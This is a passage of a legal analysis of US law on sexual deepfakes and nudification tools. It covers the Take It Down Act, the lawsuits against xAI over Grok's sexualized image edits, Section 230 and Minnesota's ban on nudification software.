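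Sobel's distinction is also less clear than it first appears, because a nudified photograph still contains a real record of the woman's face, and often of her pose and her bedroom. The user has put that record to a use she never allowed. Appropriation, without the requirement of commercial gain, is therefore probably the strongest basis for these laws. That basis resembles the consent rule in *Vidal*, although punishing people for a picture burdens speech much more than refusing to register a trademark.

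### Why political deepfake laws have fared worse

Rothman's *Reframing Deepfakes* observes that legislators have mostly distinguished deepfakes by the context in which they appear. Laws about elections have done badly in court. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which a federal judge permanently blocked a Hawaii law on deceptive AI-generated media about candidates. The law made it a crime to distribute such media if it risked harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or changing how people voted, unless a visible disclaimer said the content was fake. One challenger, a Honolulu resident, wanted to post a made-up image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

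Judge Shanlyn Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in honest elections, but she held that the law restricted too much speech because the state could instead answer fakes with the truth, teach voters to recognize deepfakes or keep a public database of them. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down on First Amendment grounds a California law requiring labels on altered campaign material, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025). The same judge relied on Section 230 to strike down another California law, which covered platforms that host election deepfakes. In Minnesota, however, a federal judge refused to block that state's election deepfake law while a suit against it went forward.

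Answering false speech with true speech works much less well for sexual images. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals wrote that victims of revenge porn cannot "counterspeak their way out" of such a violation. A candidate shown giving a speech he never gave can say so, and voters who believe him have no reason to hold the speech against him. A woman who announces that a nude picture is fake may be believed, but people have still seen it, and the announcement may lead more people to look.

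But the Texas court was discussing genuine images, and its remark applies to fakes only if the harm is something other than deception. A state could defend its law on sexual deepfakes as protection against lies, but a court could reply, as Park did, that correcting the lie would restrict less speech. The state could instead argue that the picture does harm even when everyone knows it is fake, which a label would not prevent. That defense relies on an interest in dignity that the Supreme Court has never clearly accepted as a reason to restrict speech, but it is the better one because it describes what victims complain about.

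Some pictures are both sexual and political. In 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic fake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. A ban with no exception for matters of public concern could make that kind of satire a crime.

### Altered photographs of real children

Courts have already held people liable for synthetic sexual images that used real children's faces. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court remarked that such "morphed" images affect real children and are in that sense closer to the images in *Ferber*, though it did not rule on them.

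*Doe v. Boland* (2012) is the most useful of these cases for civil liability. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, testified as an expert for men accused of possessing child pornography. He wanted to show that the men could not have known whether their pictures were real, so he altered stock photographs of two young girls to make them appear to be engaged in sex acts and showed the results in court. Federal prosecutors agreed not to pursue him after he admitted what he had done and apologized, but the girls' families sued under a federal law that lets victims of child pornography offenses recover at least $150,000 each.

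The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an award of $300,000. It reasoned that the pictures injured the girls' reputations and emotional well-being, even though nobody had abused them to make the images. Boland had a serious purpose, helping clients defend themselves, but he could have made his point with pictures of adults or invented children.

Boland's demonstration depended on telling the court that the pictures were fake, so the award did not rest on anyone being deceived about the girls. He also showed the pictures to a small audience. *Boland* therefore supports the idea that a sexual image can injure a person even if nobody believes it is real.

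Other federal appeals courts have reached similar results in criminal cases, for different reasons. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit treated morphed images of real children as unprotected speech. The defendant had put his granddaughter's face on pictures of adults having sex. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit thought the First Amendment did protect such a picture when the bodies belonged to adults, but held that the ban survived strict scrutiny as applied to a man who had sent one to his young half-sister. By contrast, the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *State v. Zidel* (2008) reversed the convictions of a camp photographer who had put girls' faces on adult bodies, because he had merely possessed the pictures and no child had taken part in any sexual activity.

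The Eighth Circuit's approach would be easier to extend to adults because it does not depend on a special category for child pornography. But the interest the court found compelling was the protection of children, whom the law often protects more than adults. A court could follow *Anderson* and still hold that an adult's interest in her own image is not compelling. Barker reasoned similarly in 1984 when she refused to extend *Ferber* to adult women.

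### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a genuine or synthetic intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. Only two members of Congress voted against it.

If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication did cause it. The image must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person willingly exposed in public or commercially. For genuine images, prosecutors must also show that someone made or obtained the picture in circumstances where the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For what the Act calls "digital forgeries," Congress replaced that element with a requirement that the person had not consented to the publication.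 This avoids the problem that defeated the case against VanBuren. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

A digital forgery must be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture to a reasonable person who views it as a whole, so the provision does not cover a crude collage or a cartoon. It is less clear whether it covers a convincing fake with a large label across it. A defendant could argue that a reasonable person would know from the label that the picture was fake. Prosecutors could answer that "indistinguishable" describes how realistic the body looks. If the defendant is right, the Act is easier to defend as a law against deception, but people could avoid it by adding a label.

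The criminal provisions have a good chance of surviving a challenge. They apply regardless of viewpoint, require proof that the defendant acted knowingly and exempt matters of public concern, much like the state laws that passed strict scrutiny. Their application to forgeries is less certain because the government would have to establish an interest other than preventing the disclosure of private facts.

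Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to let people report intimate images published without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Victims cannot sue the platform under the Act.

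The platform rule is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the criminal provisions. A platform has two days to decide whether a picture is intimate, whether the request is genuine and whether the subject consented. It is immune from suit if it removes lawful material in good faith but risks a federal case if it wrongly leaves an image up, so the safe course is to remove whatever people complain about. The Act provides no way for the person who posted the picture to object. A court could see this as a prior restraint, as Barker did with the Indianapolis ordinance. But the platform rule covers a much narrower class of material than the ordinance did, and speed matters to victims because copies spread quickly. In October 2025 Haynes Boone called the Act largely untested and noted that free speech advocates feared vague wording and selective enforcement by the commission.

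### A federal right to sue

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses a genuine intimate image of them knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly disregarding whether they did. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a similar claim for sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it without opposition in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

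The bill covers a wider range of defendants than the Take It Down Act. A victim could sue anyone who distributed a deepfake, made one intending to disclose it, or asked for and received one. A label or disclaimer would be no defense. Victims could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to a sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Without that option, a woman with no lost wages could win very little, because many victims would struggle to put a dollar value on their humiliation.

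Because the bill expressly covers fakes that deceive nobody, its supporters could not defend it as a law against lies. They would have to persuade a court that using someone's likeness this way is itself an injury, and they could cite *Boland* in support only by analogy.

### Who is liable, and who is missing

All of these laws focus on people who make, share or host particular images.

| Law | Who can be liable | What they must know or do |
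|---|---|---|
| State laws on genuine images | The person who distributes the image | Varies, from intent to harm to negligence about consent |
| Federal child pornography law, as in *Boland* | The person who makes or distributes the altered image | Act knowingly |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | The person who publishes the image or threatens to | Publish or threaten knowingly |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | The platform | Fail to remove the image after a valid request |
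| 2022 federal civil claim | The person who discloses a genuine image | Know of, or recklessly disregard, the lack of consent |
| DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it | The person who makes the deepfake to disclose it, distributes it, or solicits and receives it | Know of, or recklessly disregard, the lack of consent |

None of these laws names the company that supplied the software. Suppose a student uses a nudification app on a classmate's photograph and sends the result to his friends. The student has probably committed a federal crime if he published it online, and any public platform that carries it must take it down on request. The company that built and advertised the app did not send the picture, and it has no duty to remove anything unless it also hosts users' posts.

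A victim could argue that the company "produced" the image together with the student, but she would still have to show that the company knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent. A company that runs a general-purpose image service could plausibly deny this. Denial would be harder for a company that advertises its app's ability to undress women, since few of its customers are likely to have the women's consent. Minnesota has tried to address this problem with a law aimed at the tools themselves.

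## Can AI companies be sued under existing law?

People who want to hold an AI company responsible for sexual images have mostly had to rely on older law, such as the rules on defective products and false advertising. The main test is the litigation over Grok, a chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. When the images began appearing on the social network X, xAI owned X as well as building Grok and offering it to the public. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

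### What happened on X

In late December 2025, X opened Grok's image editing to all its users. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the result publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

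The widely quoted figure of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The group counted 12,995 images, or 65 percent, as sexualized and applied that share to the full total. It also found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Sampling error barely affects the main estimate, but the true number of sexualized images of children could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

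The group's definition matters more than sampling error. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether they had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Conger and her colleagues had two AI models analyze 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million showed women in a sexualized way. Neither estimate is a count of illegal images, since a fake bikini picture generally falls outside the laws on intimate images. This is one reason victims have turned to other claims.

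On January 8, X limited the feature to paying users. A week later, it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

### The suits and rulings so far

On January 23, 2026, a South Carolina woman sued xAI in the Northern District of California, a federal trial court. In her complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), she says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on January 2 and found the next morning that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to take it down, then removed it on the third day, after more than 100 people had viewed it. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in a sexualized or revealing fake without their consent.

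Three more plaintiffs have joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. One is a New Jersey man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her.

Judge P. Casey Pitts's reported rulings in that case are procedural and do not decide whether any of the claims is legally valid. In July he let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. xAI asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to bring any lawsuits. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that he refused both requests on September 28.

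A second proposed class action in the same court concerns child sexual abuse material. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in xAI's suit against that state, says five children are now plaintiffs in the class action. Two Arkansas families filed their own federal suits in July 2026, alleging that Grok generated such material from pictures of their daughters, who are under 15. The memorandum also says SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases.

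Governments have sued as well. Baltimore did so in March 2026, and Virginia and Oregon on November 23.

### Defective design

Doe's leading claim is strict liability for a defective design, which does not require proof of carelessness. Under California law, she must show that Grok is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect was a substantial cause of her injury when someone used Grok in a foreseeable way. She can prove a defect by showing that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs available. She can sue even though a stranger was using the software, because California allows claims by injured bystanders.

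Doe alleges that Grok had four defects: it had no safeguard to ensure that people appeared in sexualized images only with their consent, its editing process created such images, it posted them publicly, and it could not delete its own posts when the people in them objected. She lists safer alternatives that she says competitors use, such as removing sexual material from training data, blocking suspicious prompts and checking finished pictures before anyone sees them. She also quotes instructions xAI published for Grok, which by default impose "no restrictions on adult sexual content."

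This claim punishes a design choice, but the First Amendment still applies because a jury has to consider what the pictures show. An image editor that put hats on strangers, for example, would hardly be defective. But the alleged defect is viewpoint-neutral, because it would exist whether a picture flattered Doe or mocked her. *Hudnut* would be a serious obstacle only if she had to prove that Grok portrays women as inferior. Her arguments about public posting and deletion are the safest, since xAI could fix both problems without preventing anyone from making a picture.

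Product law may give her more trouble. Courts developed it for physical goods and have been unwilling to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a product claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The judge in *Garcia* did let product claims about the Character.AI app's design go forward. But strict liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, and Doe alleges distress, harm to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid time off work.

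### Negligence

To prove negligence, Doe must show that xAI owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her harm. She would rely largely on the same list of missing safeguards. She also argues that xAI should have foreseen the abuse, because sexual deepfakes were already common on X and because in August 2025 Grok had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity.

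People usually have no duty to stop strangers from hurting each other, but Doe alleges that xAI's own software altered her photograph and posted the result. Her claim also differs from the one that failed in *Olivia N.*, where the plaintiff blamed viewers' imitation of a television scene, because Doe says the picture itself injured her. Like the design claim, this one would hold xAI liable for how it built and ran Grok, not for a message.

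### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. A private person can sue over one only if it injured her differently from everyone else. Doe says the public has a right to be free of nonconsensual sexual fakes, and that she suffered a special injury because she appeared in one.

This is probably her weakest claim. The right not to appear in such a picture belongs to each person separately, and many private wrongs do not amount to the violation of a public right. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law in a comparable way when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids.

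This claim is also the closest to the theory behind the Indianapolis ordinance. Doe supports it by arguing that Grok's pictures promote "the cultural normalization of image-based sexual abuse." That harm occurs only if the pictures change what viewers think is acceptable, so Easterbrook's reasoning about mental intermediation applies directly. To that extent, liability would punish a message. Doe would do better to rely on the injury to the people in the pictures.

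### Appropriation of likeness

California lets people sue anyone who uses their identity for gain without consent. Under the common law, Doe must show that xAI used her likeness to its own advantage and that this harmed her. A California statute also requires her to show that xAI used her likeness knowingly, and did so in a product or for advertising or sales. A plaintiff who wins under the statute receives at least $750, plus any profits from the use. For a class of 100,000 people, the minimum would be $75 million.

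Doe argues that xAI used women's likenesses to sell Grok. The best evidence for this comes from after January 8, when Grok's account answered requests for such pictures by saying that editing was for paying subscribers and giving a link to subscribe. Her own picture dates from January 3, when the feature was free, but she describes that period as a free trial. xAI can reply that it did not choose her photograph, that nobody subscribed because of her, and that an automated edit is not a knowing use.

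*Hudnut* matters little to a claim for using someone's likeness without permission, because that claim doesn't depend on what the picture implies. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a related claim by a human cannonball against a television station that had broadcast his entire act. California courts protect works that transform a likeness into mainly the artist's own expression, but a realistic fake would probably be hard to defend on that ground, because users want the woman to be recognizable.

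### Federal claims over child sexual abuse material

The federal law that the two girls' families used in *Doe v. Boland* applies only if the defendant committed one of several child pornography crimes against the victim. Those crimes include making or distributing pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The plaintiff must prove that she was a minor, that she is recognizable, that the picture is explicit enough and that the defendant acted knowingly. Many of the bikini pictures would not be explicit enough.

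These claims treat the picture as an injury to a particular child, so they do not depend on a design standard, a promise or any message about women. *Hudnut* does not bar them, and several appeals courts have upheld liability for altered pictures of real children.

Knowledge is the hard element to prove. Boland altered the photographs himself, while xAI's servers can produce a picture that no employee ever sees. The children in the California class action allege that xAI kept selling access to Grok while knowing that people used it to make such material. Some of the pictures came from another company's app, but the children say the model still ran on xAI's servers. Knowing that some customers make illegal pictures is different from knowing about a particular picture, and the Supreme Court has read "knowingly" strictly in this area. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), it required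 prosecutors to prove that a distributor knew the performer was a minor.

### Consumer protection

The government suits are mainly about false assurances. A state has to show that a company misled consumers and, to get the highest penalties, that the company did so willfully. It does not have to prove that any particular picture was illegal.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) describes the two newest complaints. Virginia alleges that SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies misrepresented Grok's safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. Oregon makes similar allegations and adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends on how a court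 counts violations. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement or omission separately. In an earlier suit, Baltimore similarly objects that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to giga.law's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*.

On January 14, for example, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only for imaginary adults. A court could compare such a statement with what Grok was doing at the time. X's safety team said in response to the new suits that X and Grok prohibit nonconsensual explicit images of real people, and that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards.

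*Hudnut* poses little obstacle to these claims, because the government may punish misleading commercial speech and the judge does not need to decide what Grok's pictures imply about women. But a company can escape liability by promising less. An app that openly advertised its ability to undress anyone would not have misled its customers. Oregon's unconscionability claim could cover that app too, but only because it challenges the product itself rather than what the company said about it. Restitution for consumers would also do little for a woman whose picture was altered by a stranger if she never bought anything from xAI.

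### Did someone else supply the picture?

Section 230 could defeat many of these claims before a judge considers the First Amendment. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. But a company is also such a provider if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a user makes a fake elsewhere and posts it on X, X is normally immune from suits over hosting it, but immunity is disputed for pictures that Grok makes.

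xAI has a reasonable argument that users supply them. The user picks the photograph and decides that the woman in it should appear undressed. In its suit against Minnesota, the company described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create," as the Minnesota Attorney General points out. Someone who retouches a photograph by hand is responsible for the result, although the editing software computes every pixel. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit said that a website does not develop unlawful content merely by offering neutral tools that people use for unlawful purposes.

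The same decision contains the better argument for the plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Its example was a website that deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying someone did not steal an artwork. Doe's photograph was harmless when she posted it. A user typed an instruction, but Grok drew the body that made the picture harmful, whereas a word processor adds nothing comparable when someone uses it to write a libel.

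Others have taken the plaintiffs' side. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting other people's content and so fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. None of these statements binds a court, but the plaintiffs should win this argument for pictures that Grok's own account posted, since xAI's system both generated and published them. A chatbot that accurately repeats what a website says about someone would be a harder case.

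A company that relies on both Section 230 and the First Amendment also risks contradicting itself. If xAI says the pictures are its own expression, it can hardly say that someone else supplied them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to apply Section 230 to videos that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. xAI can avoid the problem by relying on its users' free speech rights instead, but Minnesota disputes its right to do so.

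Section 230 affects the claims differently:

- **Design.** In the litigation over social media addiction, a California federal judge let some design claims proceed because they did not concern publishing, Courthouse News reported.
- **False assurances.** In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over an app's broken promise to unmask bullies. But in September 2026 a California judge held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The scam apps in that case came from outsiders, whereas xAI made Grok.
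- **Likeness.** Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law. The Ninth Circuit reads this exception as covering only federal law, so it would not help Doe's state claims, while the appeals court in Philadelphia has applied it to a state claim like hers.
- **Child sexual abuse material.** The statute exempts federal criminal law, but courts have generally held that this exemption does not cover civil suits based on the same crimes.

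A company that is denied Section 230 protection early in a case may have to wait a long time to appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from such rulings in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen. Plaintiffs in California's federal courts who get past a motion to dismiss can therefore usually demand internal documents, which makes a settlement more likely.

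### What the company must have known

Even without Section 230, the First Amendment may require proof of fault. In *Smith v. California*, the Los Angeles bookseller case, the Supreme Court did not say exactly how much a seller must know about an obscene book. In later obscenity cases, it has required knowledge of what the material contains, but not knowledge that it is illegal.

The Court returned to the subject in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Court held that the state also had to show at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would regard his words as threats. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that people unsure whether their words count as threats would otherwise hold back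 lawful speech.

Both were criminal cases. In civil defamation suits, the Constitution sometimes lets private citizens win by proving only negligence. The Minnesota Supreme Court also accepted negligence about consent when it upheld the state's law on intimate images. Doe's negligence claim may therefore require enough fault to satisfy the Constitution. Her strict liability claims require no fault, so they are the most vulnerable if a court decides that Grok's pictures are speech.

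The concern behind *Smith* applies only partly to an AI company. A bookseller cannot read every book in the shop, but an AI company can use software to check every picture before releasing it. The software will make mistakes, and it cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. A company that had to pay for every mistake might refuse to generate pictures of any real person in swimwear, even for a model editing her own photographs.

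Recklessness would be easier to prove for later pictures than for Doe's. Hers appeared on January 3, a few days into the surge. By January 8, when X put the feature behind a paywall, xAI almost certainly knew about the abuse. X knew about Doe's picture once she reported it, but left it up until the third day.

### When supplying a tool counts as helping

Most of Doe's claims allege that xAI itself injured her. A plaintiff who instead accuses a company of helping a user commit a wrong faces two recent, unanimous Supreme Court decisions.

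In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The group had used their sites to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew this. The Supreme Court held that the companies had not aided the attack, because they had treated the group like any other user and had no special connection to it. Aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and failing to stop it is not normally enough.

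*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar reasoning to products. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels and kept selling to them anyway. The Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal gun sales. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and their failure to police dealers was mostly inaction. Designing guns that appealed to criminals did not change the result, since the same guns appealed to many lawful buyers.

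A developer of a general-purpose image model resembles those gun makers. It may know that some users will create sexual deepfakes, but most of the pictures users make are lawful. A company that builds an app for undressing women in ordinary photographs is much more like Paladin, the publisher of the murder manual, because the app's main use is wrongful. Grok falls between the two. Its maker promised that "spicy" mode would produce nudity, which is lawful when it shows invented or consenting adults. Both Supreme Court decisions interpreted federal statutes, so state courts may define aiding more broadly under their own law.

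### Makers and sellers, developers and deployers

Under the ordinance, an assault victim could recover damages from the maker of pornography without proving that the maker knew the material was pornography, but had to prove such knowledge to recover from a seller. That distinction made some sense when people who made films had watched them. With AI-generated pictures, the user is usually the one who knows what is being made.

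| Role today | What it usually knows about a picture | Nearest role in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whose photograph it is and what the request was | Maker |
| Deployer that runs the model | Little, but it can inspect every picture | Seller who can check the stock |
| Developer of a downloadable model | Nothing, and it cannot inspect anything | Camera manufacturer, which the ordinance did not cover |
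| Platform | What people report to it | Exhibitor |

A law that copied the old distinction and made developers strictly liable as "makers" would therefore apply the harshest rule to the company that may know least. Liability makes more sense where a company has control over the picture. xAI had a great deal of control in January 2026, because its servers made the pictures and Grok's account posted them.

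xAI wants users to bear the cost. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that xAI relies on its terms of service, which it says require him to reimburse it for suits by his victims. In its complaint, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026.

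This theory depends on whether users agreed to the terms. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to enforce them against a Grok user in a privacy case because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave clear enough notice, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. That ruling does not bind the Texas court hearing xAI's suit. Even if xAI wins, its contract with a user cannot bar claims by a victim who never agreed to it, and few users could afford to reimburse the company for a class action.

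## How is the first American law against nudification tools faring in court?

On May 7, 2026, Minnesota Governor Tim Walz signed H.F. 1606, the first state law to forbid supplying software that makes realistic fake nudes of real people. Legislators passed it 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. A trial judge twice refused to block enforcement, but an appeals court blocked it on October 2 without giving reasons. None of these rulings decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

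### Whom the law binds

The act, published as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They may not let users nudify a picture or video with the service, or do it for them. A separate clause bars anyone from advertising or promoting such a service, so a paid influencer could break the law without running any software.

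A student who uploads a classmate's photograph does not violate this act but may violate other state and federal laws. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill," which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. A person who installs a downloadable model and trains it on a few dozen photographs probably uses that much skill. The model's developer may therefore be exempt, while a company that offers the same model as a one-click service is not. This is sensible because only the company can inspect the pictures users make.

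But the exemption depends on how hard a tool is to use, and a fake hurts its subject just as much when it takes great skill to make. It may also be hard to tell which tools are exempt. Minnesota's lawyers gave Photoshop as an example of a program people may still use, but Photoshop now has AI features that fill in part of a picture from a short description.

### What counts as nudifying

Under the law, software nudifies an image of an identifiable person if the altered image shows an "intimate part" that was not visible in the original. The altered image must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

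Minnesota's nudification law takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's sexual assault law. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* notes that the definition covers the groin, inner thighs, buttocks and breasts as well as the genitals. It is not limited to women's breasts or to uncovered skin, and the act does not require the picture to be sexually explicit. The state's lawyers accepted some of the consequences, telling the court that a picture of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo is lawful but that software may not alter a picture of a fully clothed man to show him in one.

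The law therefore covers many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026, which mostly fell outside the laws on intimate images. It may also cover an edit that removes a man's shirt.

Other parts of the definition are less clear. If a user describes a celebrity in words and uploads nothing, there may be no "original" image to compare with the result. A large label reading "AI-generated" might also exempt a picture from the law, as it might under the Take It Down Act.

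A company can violate the law even if the subject did not object, nobody shared the picture and the company did not know about it. The attorney general's press release describes the law as a ban on "publication" of nudified images, but a company violates it as soon as a user makes one.

### What a violation costs

The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental suffering, and for punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of the service, so the penalty would not grow if a picture went viral. Gizmodo reported incorrectly that the fine applies every time someone accesses a deepfake.

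A Minnesota court can hear a victim's suit if either side lives in the state, so blocking Minnesota users may not fully protect a company. If a man in Wisconsin nudifies a photograph of a woman in Duluth, she can sue in Minnesota, though it is unclear whether the ban covers what he did in Wisconsin.

The law resembles the Indianapolis ordinance in making suppliers pay, but the two differ in most other ways.

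| | Indianapolis ordinance (1984) | Minnesota H.F. 1606 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mainly makers, sellers, exhibitors and distributors of pornography | Owners and operators of nudification services, and anyone who promotes them |
| Trigger | Graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women, in pictures or words | A realistic picture or video that adds an intimate part to an identifiable person |
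| Viewpoint | Depended on how the work portrayed women | Irrelevant |
| Fault | Knowledge, or reason to know, for damages in trafficking claims and from sellers in assault claims | None stated |
| Plaintiff | Any woman for trafficking; otherwise the person wronged | The person in the picture, or the attorney general |
| Remedy | Compensation and an order to stop | Up to triple damages, punitive damages, court orders, and penalties of up to $500,000 per use |

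Unlike the ordinance, Minnesota's law is viewpoint-neutral. It applies whether the fake shows a woman as a man's equal or as his servant, and regardless of what its maker thinks of her. It also protects a particular person rather than women in general, so the state does not have to prove that nudified pictures change how men think. *Hudnut* would therefore not require a court to strike it down.

However, Minnesota's law is stricter about fault than the Indianapolis ordinance was. The Indianapolis council amended its ordinance so that a shop would not owe damages for trafficking in material it had no reason to recognize as pornography. The text of Minnesota's law gives companies no such defense.

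### xAI's objections

Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) quotes xAI calling the statute "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech." xAI mainly objects that the law covers many lawful pictures, such as a nude picture an adult wants of herself, one that two partners agree to make, or a cartoon of a politician as a shirtless strongman. xAI offered the court a picture of two governors, J. B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The law has no exception for work with political, artistic, scientific, medical, educational, journalistic or religious value.

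xAI also objects to liability for pictures that nobody shares. It accepts that a state may forbid people to distribute fake nudes of others without their consent, but it says that a picture one user makes and keeps is a different matter.

xAI's last objection is to strict liability. The company says it already forbids users to nudify real people and enforces that rule, yet it would owe a penalty whenever someone got past its filters. Its complaint calculates that 100,000 pictures could bring $50 billion in penalties. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the maximum penalty every time, and a judge could impose far less. Still, a company has to consider the worst case when deciding which pictures to allow.

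The law had an effect almost immediately. xAI told the court that it had turned off nudification for users in Minnesota. It also reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing prompts from the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. The company did not say how many of those prompts were harmless. If many were, the figure supports xAI's claim that the law suppresses lawful pictures.

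### Whose speech is at stake

Minnesota first responds that xAI has no free speech right to assert. The state argues that building a platform on which other people make pictures is not speech, and xAI itself calls Grok's image generator a "tool" and a "product." That description helps xAI argue under Section 230 that users supply the pictures, but it weakens the company's free speech claim because it suggests that any right to make the pictures belongs to the users.

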